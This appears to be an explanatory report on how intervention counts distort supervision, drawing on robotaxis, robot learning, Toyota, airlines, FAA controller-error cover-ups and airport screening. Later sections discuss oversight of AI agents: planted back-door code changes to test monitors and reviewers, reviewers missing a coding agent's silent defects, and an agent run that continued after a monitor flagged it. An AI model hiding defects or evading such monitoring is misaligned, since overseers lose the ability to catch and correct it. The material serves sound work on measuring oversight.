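Waymo and Motional measure how long their assistants take, which could discourage corrections even if no one counts them. At Motional, the car often proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. Approving it presumably takes less time. If approval takes five seconds and drawing a new path takes 30, an assistant judged on speed loses 25 seconds by correcting the car. In the threshold formula, those lost seconds act like *k*, the penalty for an intervention. The size of the effect would depend on how much weight managers give to speed,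 which neither company disclosed.

Both companies also use measures that could offset this pressure. Waymo checks whether answers are correct in a sample of events, and it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake until the person retrains. An assistant who hastily approves a bad plan therefore also risks a penalty if a reviewer finds the error. May Mobility reviews its records for sessions that staff could have handled better, turns each one into a training simulation, and counsels the assistant. It dismisses people whose errors persist or are severe enough.

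### California's standards for remote staff

In April 2026, California adopted rules that set separate standards for remote assistants and remote drivers. The rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define a remote assistant as someone who can give a car information, advice or new goals, and a remote driver as someone who does part or all of the driving in real time. The DMV says it revised both definitions to match an engineering standard after companies objected to its draft.

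Companies may assign a request only to an assistant trained and certified for that type of request. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but the rule does not require an American one. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences.

Remote drivers face stricter requirements. Each needs an individual permit, three years with a valid licence, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. A company that uses remote driving must also tell the DMV how it will limit fatigue. The corresponding section on assistants has no such requirement.

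Assistants and remote drivers must both be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there. An assistant therefore needs a way to intervene, as well as to respond to the car's requests for help. The standards do not specify when an assistant should stop a car on their own initiative, or restrict how employers judge assistants who do.

California's rules set no ratio of cars to remote assistants, but companies must explain to the DMV how they decide how many assistants should be available. From July 2026, they must also have staff who can answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, which limits how far they can cut their total remote workforce. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the data companies must now report, but the list does not include the frequency of remote assistance.

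*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the November 2026 version of a bill in Washington, DC, would go further, letting the city limit remote operators' hours and set ratios of operators to cars. A ratio would reduce the financial reward for cutting requests, because the company could not then assign more cars to each operator. At the federal level, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he was preparing legislation on remote staff, including "robust reporting requirements", and had asked the national road safety regulator to investigate.

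### How a takeover becomes training data

According to Motional's letter, path plans that a human has reviewed can also become "high-confidence training data" for the fleet, which is meant to reduce the cars' need for help. If an assistant approves a poor plan to save time, the approval could affect cars that the assistant never helped.

Developers of robot arms rely on corrections more directly. A person watches the robot, takes over with a hand controller when it starts to go wrong, then hands control back. Software records the camera images, what the robot did before the takeover and what the person did during it. Engineers use the recordings to update the robot's *policy*, the program that determines its next action from sensor data. The robot tries again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

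*HG-DAgger* (2019), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, describes an early method for learning from corrections and tests it on simulated and real driving. An older method, DAgger, had an expert label the right action for the situations the robot reached, which is difficult without holding the controls. With HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control, and the policy learns to imitate what the expert does in between. The method also estimates the policy's uncertainty, and uses the estimates from the moments when experts took over to set a limit above which the policy is probably unsafe.

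*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to higher scores. The robot loses a point when a person intervenes and otherwise scores zero. The person does not have to perform the task well, as long as they can recognise when the robot is doing badly. Real robot arms trained this way learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth.

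Newer systems mostly score the task itself. HIL-SERL, the robot-training method from the opening section, adds the human's corrections to the training data but rewards the robot for completing the task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with scoring in π\*0.6, a model it released in November 2025 that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate network estimates how far the robot is from finishing. During training, the company labels an action as good if it brings the robot closer to success than the network expected, and it labels every human correction as good. When the robot is at work, the model is instructed to produce good actions. Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, and that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

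### When a missed intervention becomes a reward

When a robot learns from a score like RLIF's, supervisors who hold back from intervening can lead the robot to favor a dangerous action. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and there appears to be no published case of a robot that learned to behave dangerously because its supervisors were judged by how often they intervened.

Suppose a warehouse robot can squeeze past a worker or take a longer, safe route. It loses 1 point whenever a supervisor stops it. It loses 0.8 points for taking the long route, because its engineers deduct points for lost time. If supervisors stop 90% of its attempts to squeeze past, it loses an average of 0.9 points per attempt and learns to take the long route. If they stop only 70%, it loses an average of 0.7 points and learns to squeeze past, as it would at any rate below 80%.

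The penalty of 5 in the opening section's worked example would be enough to reverse this robot's preference, because that penalty reduced the share of hazards caught by the same amount.

| Attempts that supervisors stop | Average cost of an attempt | Route the robot learns | Interventions per 100 trips | Dangerous passes per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | Long | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | Past the worker | 70 | 30 |
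| 30% | 0.3 | Past the worker | 30 | 70 |

The last two columns describe the robot after training, excluding attempts it makes only to explore. When supervisors hold back, interventions eventually increase here, because the robot now tries the dangerous route on every trip. A manager who responded by putting more pressure on supervisors might reduce interventions from 70 to 30 but more than double the dangerous passes.

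Late interventions can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to points lost later, so a delayed penalty does less to discourage the mistake that led to it. Suppose the robot chooses ten actions a second and each step reduces the weight of a later loss by 3%. A takeover one second after the robot commits to passing the worker then counts as a loss of only 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74 points. Even if a supervisor stopped every attempt, a one-second delay would make the dangerous route look better than the long one, as long as the long route's 0.8-point loss still counted in full.

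The example depends on the robot losing points for taking the safe route. RLIF's basic score doesn't deduct points for time, so a robot that took this longer route without interruption would lose none. It would learn to avoid the worker even if supervisors stopped only one attempt in ten. The reversal could still happen with that score if nervous supervisors often interrupted the robot on the safe route too.

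Engineers can also deduct points for harm. Let *s* be the share of attempts that supervisors stop and *m* the average number of points the robot loses on an attempt that nobody stops. An attempt then costs

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

With *s* at 70%, the robot prefers the safe route once *m* exceeds one-third. If *m* is above 0.8, the robot prefers the safe route no matter how rarely supervisors step in. But if only one in 100 unstopped attempts injures the worker, engineers would have to deduct more than 80 points per injury to raise *m* above 0.8. A real robot would also have to cause injuries to learn from the deduction, unless engineers trained it in simulation or penalized it for passing too close.

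### Which training methods are exposed

Any method that deducts points for a takeover is vulnerable to this reversal if the robot also gains something from the dangerous action. The risk is greatest when the score doesn't measure harm separately.

HG-DAgger learns only from what the human does during a takeover, so it does not have this weakness. If a supervisor lets a dangerous action pass, the policy is not rewarded for it, though it may keep the habit because it was not corrected. When supervisors take over late, however, the training data contain more examples of last-moment rescues and fewer of keeping well clear of danger. The limit on the policy's doubt may also end up too high, because the supervisors waited until the policy was in less familiar situations.

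Some imitation methods also copy the robot's own actions. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues give extra weight to human corrections and little weight to the robot's actions just before them. This scheme treats a dangerous action that nobody interrupts as acceptable, so the robot may learn to repeat it.

HIL-SERL and π\*0.6 do not deduct points for takeovers, so supervisors who hold back do not directly raise the score of a dangerous action, but they do deprive the robot of examples of how to recover. If the dangerous action is also quicker and usually succeeds, a score based on finishing the task may favour it. Under such a score, snatching a cup from beside someone's hand counts as a success unless the robot's engineers record the near miss as a failure.

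## Workplaces that protect the decision to step in

Toyota expects its assembly workers to call for help as soon as they suspect a problem. An airline with a "no-fault" go-around policy promises not to discipline pilots for abandoning a landing, and US air traffic controllers can report their own errors without punishment. These arrangements are all meant to bring *k*, the penalty in the threshold formula, close to zero. Toyota's workers do seem to call for help often, though the evidence comes mostly from consultants and journalists. Pilots still land from about 97% of the approaches that their airlines' rules require them to abandon. The number of errors controllers reported rose sharply, but probably partly because they were making more of them.

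### The andon cord

An *andon cord* hangs beside an assembly line so that any worker can pull it to signal a problem. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), Toyota traces the principle to a 1924 loom that stopped itself when it detected certain faults, so that one person could watch several looms. A worker on a car line is only partly a supervisor, because many of the problems arise in the worker's own assembly job rather than in the machinery.

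When a worker pulls the cord, the line usually keeps moving while a team leader comes to try to solve the problem, as Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains. The line stops only if the car reaches a fixed position with the problem unsolved. In Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), a visitor to a Toyota plant in Japan reports seeing about one team leader for every eight workers and says that leaders arrive within seconds. Toyota has since begun replacing cords with waist-high buttons, according to Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* (2014).

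This design reduces both the penalty for an unneeded intervention and its cost, *c*. Suppose a missed defect costs 100 and an unneeded stop costs 10. Even with no penalty, a worker should wait until the chance of a defect passes 9%. If an unneeded pull costs only 1, because it takes a minute of a team leader's time, the threshold falls to 1%. Toyota can then sensibly ask workers to pull the cord on suspicion alone, but it has to employ enough team leaders to respond.

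The best-known figures come from a BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord roughly 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Michigan. If every pull at Georgetown had stopped production for one minute, the plant would have lost 33 hours a week, so most pulls must have ended without a long stop.

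Lean Blog attributes Ford's low figure to fear and mistrust. That is plausible, since a new plant should have many problems to report, but the count alone cannot prove it. The plants may have differed in size, and Ford's workers may have had other ways to call for help.

### "Never stop the line"

General Motors (GM) had the opposite rule, according to a 2010 radio documentary that This American Life introduces in *NUMMI 2015* (2015). NUMMI was a plant in Fremont, California, that GM and Toyota opened together in 1984 on the site of a closed GM factory. Everyone at GM knew the rule "Never stop the line", the programme says in a passage quoted by the link blog inks. Cars came off the line with missing parts, and hundreds of badly assembled ones sat outside awaiting repair.

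GM reasoned that workers would stop the line all the time because they didn't want to work. In the formula, a worker who gains a rest from each stop has a negative *k*, which lowers the threshold and leads to unneeded stops. Toyota's system gives workers less opportunity for this, because a pull brings a team leader to the workstation while the line is still moving.

Most of NUMMI's workers had worked at the old GM plant, which makes it harder to blame the earlier defects on the workforce. But Toyota changed much more than the rule about stopping, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cord. The labour publication Labor Notes called most of the programme's success story a myth. A second Labor Notes article, *'This American Life' on Auto Workers*, says that Toyota's methods made jobs more repetitive and stressful, which could be true even if workers were free to pull the cord.

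Toyota's managers told visitors that they wanted workers to pull the cord. Bodek (2013) recalls in *Come to Work, But Don’t Pull the Cord* that when Gary Convis, who ran the Georgetown plant, was asked what he expected of his workers, he answered, "Come to work, and pull the cord". This is good evidence of what managers said they wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened to a worker who pulled the cord ten times in a shift.

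According to a popular story, Toyota's managers once treated a fall in cord pulls as a problem because they suspected that workers had stopped speaking up. The story appears to have no traceable first-hand source. It fits Convis's remark, but that may only explain why people repeat it. A fall in pulls could also mean fewer defects, so a manager would have to check how many faulty cars reached the end of the line before treating the fall as a problem.

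### The landing that pilots should abandon

In a *go-around*, pilots abandon a landing, climb away and usually try again. Airlines require one when an approach is unstable, meaning that below a certain height the aircraft is outside set limits on, for example, speed, rate of descent or flight path. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation has recommended 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines' policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds even one limit.

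A no-fault policy means the airline will not punish pilots for going around, even if the landing would have been safe. Without one, a pilot might worry about explaining the extra fuel and the late arrival. In the accident-prone last minutes of a flight, the airline wants the pilot to think only about whether to land.

In their report for the Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) write that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. About 4% of approaches are unstable, so a million approaches would include about 40,000 unstable ones, of which 1,200 would end in a go-around and 38,800 in a landing. They estimate that going around could have prevented about half of all accidents. This estimate is rough and depends on hindsight, because a go-around could have prevented almost any landing accident.

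In the Foundation's survey of 2,340 pilots, only 3% to 7% in each group said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches. Most pilots therefore saw little penalty for intervening, so fear of the employer does not explain the 38,800 landings.

Some of the pilots had experienced both outcomes in the previous five years. The survey randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable approach that continued to a landing.

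| Pilots' answers | Described a go-around | Described a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Expected company support for going around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of pressure from peers or the profession to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Felt afterwards that they should have decided differently (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

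The two groups expected almost the same support from their companies, but differed greatly in how dangerous they thought the approach was. In the formula, protection from blame lowers the threshold without changing *p*, the probability of harm that the pilot perceives. A pilot who is sure that the aircraft will settle down in time has no reason to go around, even if the airline wouldn't blame them for doing so.

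Part of the difference in perceived danger was probably real, because the go-arounds had more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Memory may have added to the difference, since pilots can easily remember an approach as manageable when it ended in a safe landing. The random assignment determined which event a pilot described, not what the pilot had decided at the time, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the pilots' judgement.

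### Why protection from blame was not enough

Many pilots considered their airline's limits unrealistic. They thought they could correct excess speed or an overly fast descent as late as 500 feet, well below the height at which some policies required a go-around. Each safe landing from an unstable approach would tend to reinforce this view. Blajev and Curtis call the result a "normalization of deviance", in which breaking the rule becomes the normal way to fly.

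Going around has its own dangers. Flight crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in about one in ten go-arounds. Pilots rarely go around, so they get little practice at it outside training. Some of the 97% who landed were therefore probably right to do so, and their decision not to intervene was not a failure to prevent harm. The report recommends changing the criteria so that they do not require a go-around when landing carries very little risk.

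The other pilot also affects the decision to go around. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Fewer than half of those who landed said the crew had discussed going around. A promise from the airline doesn't help a junior first officer who is reluctant to challenge the captain.

Managers often did not know how rarely their pilots obeyed the rule. Of 128 managers surveyed, 45% said they knew their own airline's compliance rate. Those who gave a figure put it at 34% on average, more than ten times the industry rate. Few managers answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

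Airlines' flight-data systems could have corrected these estimates, but many alerted managers only when an aircraft exceeded several limits, even though pilots were required to go around after exceeding one. A crew that landed after a minor violation might therefore hear nothing about it and reasonably conclude that the airline didn't mind. The threat of a reprimand is also weaker when managers don't find out about these landings.

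Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. JR West, by contrast, sent train drivers for retraining after an overrun. Blajev and Curtis also favour automatic warnings in the cockpit, which may be the most effective single measure because pilots would not have to judge whether the approach was stable. A couple of airlines told the project in confidence that their pilots complied almost every time. If so, the industry's 3% compliance rate is not inevitable, but the report does not explain how those airlines did better.

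### Controllers' errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, counted controllers' errors rather than their interventions. It recorded an *operational error* when a controller let aircraft come too close together. Near airports, controllers generally had to keep them three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Like an intervention count, the error count could be influenced by the people whose performance it measured.

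The approach-control centre at Dallas-Fort Worth reported two operational errors in the first half of 2004 and 36 in the second. *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (Mead, 2005) explains the increase. Mead was the Transportation Department's inspector general, and his office had begun investigating after a complaint from Anne Whiteman, who worked in air traffic control there. Since about 1996, supervisors had asked controllers whether they had kept aircraft far enough apart. If a controller said yes, the supervisor closed the case without replaying the radar recording. Reported errors rose after the manager made replays compulsory in June 2004.

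Whiteman largely blamed a scheme, introduced in 2002, that gave controllers time off if the centre went a quarter without an error. That would be a clear incentive to hide errors, but it cannot have started the practice, which began about six years earlier. The scheme may have made people less willing to end the practice.

Replays made errors harder to overlook, but managers still decided how to classify them. Scovel (2008), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, found that managers misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007. They blamed the pilot for 39 and recorded 23 as "non-events", in which the aircraft had supposedly stayed far enough apart. Fifteen of the 62 were in the two most serious categories. In some cases managers ignored the radar the controller had been watching and used data from another sensor that showed a wider gap.

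Scovel, Mead's successor, found "compelling evidence" that the relabelling was intentional but could not establish a specific motive. Two managers told investigators they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The official who checked the classifications reported to managers who had an interest in a low count. Whiteman and the controllers' union blamed performance bonuses, according to AVweb's *…Problems Solved?…*, but that remains an allegation.

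Insurance Journal's *Texas Air Traffic Controller Files Claim Against FAA* (2008) reports that the FAA said it had removed the seven managers responsible. Whiteman said she had suffered retaliation for speaking up, but the agency denied it.

*FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (Dobbs, 2009), a later audit, looked for the same relabelling elsewhere and found only three misclassified errors among 372 events. Dallas-Fort Worth was evidently unusual. But the audit examined events that facilities already had on record, so it would have missed any error that no one reported.

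There was reason to suspect many such errors. In 2003, according to Mead, the 20 centres that handle high-altitude traffic detected errors automatically and reported 684. The other 504 facilities relied on people to report errors and recorded only 501, although they handled three times as much traffic, so the centres' rate was about four times as high. Different rules may explain part of the gap, since aircraft at high altitude must stay five miles apart, but it is hard to believe that controllers near busy airports made so many fewer mistakes.

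### Reporting without punishment

The FAA then let controllers report their own errors confidentially and without punishment, under its Air Traffic Safety Action Program. It also installed software at approach-control centres and towers to flag aircraft that came too close to each other. Reported operational errors rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010.

A rise like this could mean that controllers were making more errors, that the FAA was hearing about more of them, or both. Scovel (2011), in *Further Steps Are Needed To Address Challenges With the Management and Operations*, told the Senate that the FAA had not yet determined which. The agency mostly attributed the rise to better reporting. Flying's *Controller Errors Increased 51 Percent in 2010* noted that a Washington Post story on the rise had left this explanation until its last paragraph. An organisation that encourages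 people to admit mistakes may look more dangerous as it starts to learn more.

The inspector general's later audit, *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Guzzetti, 2013), found that better reporting could not fully explain the increase in errors. Errors also rose at the high-altitude centres, where automatic detection was long established. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that had been allowed under a waiver until the FAA's safety oversight office withdrew it and reclassified them. The table separates these parts of the total; the figures for other facilities are calculated from the audit's numbers.

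| Source of reported errors | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Other facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| Reclassified landings | 0 | 147 | |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

If controllers' new willingness to report had caused most of the increase, the count should have risen much faster at the facilities that had depended on self-reporting. Excluding the reclassified landings, the count rose by almost the same percentage there as at the high-altitude centres. This counts against the FAA's explanation but does not rule it out, because real errors may have risen less near airports than at high altitude. Other changes could have raised the figures at both kinds of facility. For example, the FAA had become stricter about pilots repeating instructions correctly, and better replay tools made errors easier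 to confirm.

The most serious category of error rose only from 37 to 43, which could easily be chance. It reached 55 the following year.

The confidential programme may also have added less to the official count than the FAA supposed. About half of the events that controllers reported through it did not appear in the agency's main database, so they could not have contributed to the rise. The FAA would not otherwise have known about these events. Controllers were reporting events that their own managers had no record of, which is perhaps the best evidence that protection from punishment worked.

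Automatic detection had gaps too. The new software flagged possible losses of separation, but staff investigated only those in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. Officials could also still change the count by changing a definition. In 2011 the FAA reclassified 157 events at Charlotte airport as non-events, after senior officials judged that a disabled aircraft near the runway had not compromised safety. The audit does not accuse them of hiding anything, but without the reclassification, the year's total of 1,895 errors, almost the same as in 2010, would have been about 8% higher.

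In 2012 the FAA moved investigations from individual facilities to three regional offices, partly because of what had happened at Dallas-Fort Worth. This took the decision away from managers whose results depended on it. It also left 16 people to do work that at least 300 had previously done part-time. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities and offices that auditors visited doubted that the regional offices had enough staff or local knowledge.

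The FAA had also adopted a new measure, the number of high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation. Its goal was 20 or fewer, and the figure for 2011 was 24.5. A controller who reports a minor loss of separation improves the figure, because the report adds to the total without adding a high-risk event. The measure rewards reporting, but it can also improve when safety does not. In 2011, another 225 reports of minor losses for every 1,000 losses recorded would have met the goal with no fewer high-risk events.

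## How to measure supervisors without discouraging intervention

An employer who stops judging supervisors by how often they intervene needs another way to measure whether they catch hazards. A promise not to punish interventions does not provide one. Even under no-fault policies, airline managers often did not know how rarely their pilots abandoned unstable approaches.

Replacing the intervention rate with the share of interventions that proved necessary would still discourage intervention, because a supervisor can always raise that share by waiting until danger is obvious. In the opening section's example of 10,000 situations, a penalty on every intervention raises the share from about 8% to about 23%, but missed hazards also rise from 10 to 30. Better measures have to include the hazards on which nobody acted, and they are more expensive.

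### Counterfactual replay

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what its cars would have done if the test driver had not taken over. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed at the takeover, gives the recorded sensor data to the software that was running at the time, and calculates the car's path over the next few seconds. It then checks whether that path crosses anyone else's recorded path.

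The test car's simulated path can cross another car's recorded path even when no collision would have happened. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the driver took over and kept going. The car behind had no reason to brake, so when the simulation replays its recorded path, it hits the slower test car. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve, and counts a contact only if the vehicles still touch.

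In 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, almost all with a test driver, Waymo recorded 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 27 disengagements led to one, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. That total includes every routine switch-off, so 99.9% is not the share of drivers' worries that were unfounded.

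With so few contacts, small errors in the simulator matter. If it wrongly showed no contact in one disengagement in 1,000, it would miss about as many contacts as it found. The results also depend on assumptions about how other people would react. In one case, a car came the wrong way down a Waymo car's lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired and would not react, and the simulation ended in a 29 mph impact, but a more alert driver might have swerved. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive" and suggest giving each outcome a probability, since their models produce only one reaction to a given situation.

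Waymo built the models of other road users, keeps them proprietary and runs the simulations itself, so outsiders cannot check whether the simulated drivers brake too promptly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that a simulation of hard braking is useful only if it matches how the real car brakes. A company that wanted its record to show fewer necessary interventions could choose optimistic reaction times or, as Koopman feared, leave out near misses. An outside body with access to the logs could rerun a sample with slower reactions and see how many interventions would be judged differently.

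Replay requires detailed recordings and software that can be rerun on them. It would work for many robots but not for naviHealth, which cannot rerun a patient's recovery. It also covers only the times when somebody intervened. Sending drivers the results as grades would be unwise, because a driver who is told "no contact" after nearly every takeover may conclude that it is safe to wait.

### Planted tests

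Airports have the longest public record of testing supervisors with artificial hazards. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or other forbidden item to 1% to 4% of the bags a screener inspects. A screener who sees a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

The best evidence on how many planted threat images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. As long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between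 screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 images in six months.

The scores also predicted who would catch real items. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle forbidden objects in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of the objects. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of catching the object. But screeners caught a higher share of the planted images than of the smuggled objects, so a screener who spots 90% of the images should not be expected to stop 90% of real threats.

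Some planted images are too easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because the item seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags.

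In the worked example, if each planted test were as hard to spot as a real hazard, supervisors would catch about 45 of 50 tests before the penalty and about 35 of 50 under it. The drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop remains very uncertain. Even if supervisors really became this reluctant, a comparison with this many tests would produce a statistically significant difference only about two times in three.

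The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. In the worked example, fifty planted tests would raise the hazard rate by half. If the penalised supervisor adjusted fully to the higher rate, they would catch about 75 of the 100 real hazards instead of 70, and make about 100 more unneeded interventions. An employer might welcome that, but would have to continue the tests to keep the benefit.

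### Who runs the tests

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends testers through checkpoints with hidden threat items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The local results had probably been inflated because airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

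GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) found the same gap between local testers and a team from headquarters, and observed some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because officials always used the same bag. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, but a local director has little reason to fix tests that make the airport look good.

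From the 2018 financial year, TSA included the gap between local and headquarters test results in directors' appraisals. This is a clever incentive because directors benefit from honest local tests, but not from a high local pass rate alone. The gap narrowed in early 2018 but remained above TSA's limit for checkpoint tests. Missing data are another weakness. GAO reported in 2016 that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no threat image results in one year, partly because new machines could not run the software.

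No one appears to have published a test of this kind on people who review the work of AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose one in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Testers would insert flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They cite airports as a precedent, along with American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real flaws, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

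### Audits of uneventful periods

An auditor can look for missed hazards directly by reviewing recordings of a random sample of situations in which nobody intervened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check for research done by AI. For random samples of the AI's output, a company would record whether a person reviewed the work, what defects it had, and whether they were found during the review, after it, or only once the work was in use. A defect found after a human review is a missed intervention.

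The sample needs to be random because a filter can hide the same problems from the auditor as from the supervisor. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week, drawn from about 100,000 that automated monitors have flagged. Reviewing only flagged records may be a sensible use of their time, but it cannot reveal what the monitors missed. Asking supervisors is not a substitute for random sampling. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed its silent defects because they ran generic checks.

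Random audits are a poor way to measure missed hazards when misses are rare. The penalised supervisor leaves 9,696 situations alone, including the 30 missed hazards, so an audit of 500 would find only one or two on average, and about one audit in five would find none. Without the penalty, the average would be 0.6 and more than half of audits would find none. Even if an audit of 500 finds no misses, there could still be as many as 58, at 95% confidence. To distinguish 10 misses from 30 with 80% reliability, the auditor would have to review about 9,000 situations from each period, which is nearly all of them. At five minutes each, that would take 750 hours per period.

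A targeted sample would find more misses than a random sample of the same size. The penalty makes the supervisor ignore 839 situations that would otherwise have prompted an intervention, and about 20 of them are hazardous. An audit of 500 of these 839 situations would find about 12 misses. Auditors can't identify the situations exactly, but they could find more of them than a random draw would by using a separate record of suspicious moments, such as readings from a robot's distance sensors. The employer should also keep a smaller random sample in case the sensors have blind spots.

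An employer can spoil an audit by choosing quiet shifts, deleting recordings early or appointing an auditor who answers to the supervisors' own manager.

### Scoring misses and delays

A supervisor's score should count missed and late interventions as well as unneeded ones, each weighted by the harm it causes. In the worked example, this score would have shown the penalised supervisor doing worse even as the number of interventions fell.

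To score delay, the employer needs to know when the hazard began. A planted test supplies an exact starting time. For real events, Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up the time until a monitor flags a problem, the time until a person reviews it and the time until somebody fixes it. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A measure that stopped when the review began would have recorded this as an 18-minute response.

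Emphasizing misses also shifts supervisors' threshold for intervening, and can make them intervene too readily. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a simulated mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report cancers too readily.

It is also hard to cancel a penalty on interventions by adding one for misses. Suppose the employer discovers a miss with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *m*. The supervisor should step in when

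*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*h* + *c* + *qm*).

With *k* at 5 and the other figures unchanged, *qm* must reach 505 to return the threshold to its original 1%. An audit of 500 situations would find about one miss in 20, so *m* would have to be about 10,000, a hundred times the harm of the miss itself. Removing *k* is much easier. The score is then most useful for training and for comparing whole teams, and supervisors have less reason to hide a miss or argue about when a hazard began.

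### Separate scores for the machine and the supervisor

A single number cannot fairly measure both a machine and the person who corrects it, because a takeover that prevents a crash counts against the car and in the driver's favour. Engineers need to know about a fault even if the driver missed it, and drivers should not lose credit because the car has improved and gives them fewer chances to step in. Supervisors also control only part of what makes oversight effective. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work, as well as on the overseer's ability.

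Somebody has to classify each event to keep the scores apart. Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) offers a scheme for self-driving cars. It separates dangerous behaviour that leads to a simulated contact from mere traffic violations, and has other categories for software faults and excessive caution. Interventions caused by a driver's unfounded worry have their own category, so they need not lower the car's score. Templeton doubts that companies would classify events the same way without audits.

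The person classifying events should not know whose shift it was. Nor should they have an interest in a low total, as the managers at Dallas-Fort Worth did. A company could have two outsiders classify the same sample separately and publish how often they agree, which would expose vague or biased categories. This takes staff time, and people without local knowledge will sometimes misclassify events. The company can still influence the result by writing the definitions, so it should settle them before the period begins and recalculate older figures whenever it changes them.

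### How to read a falling count

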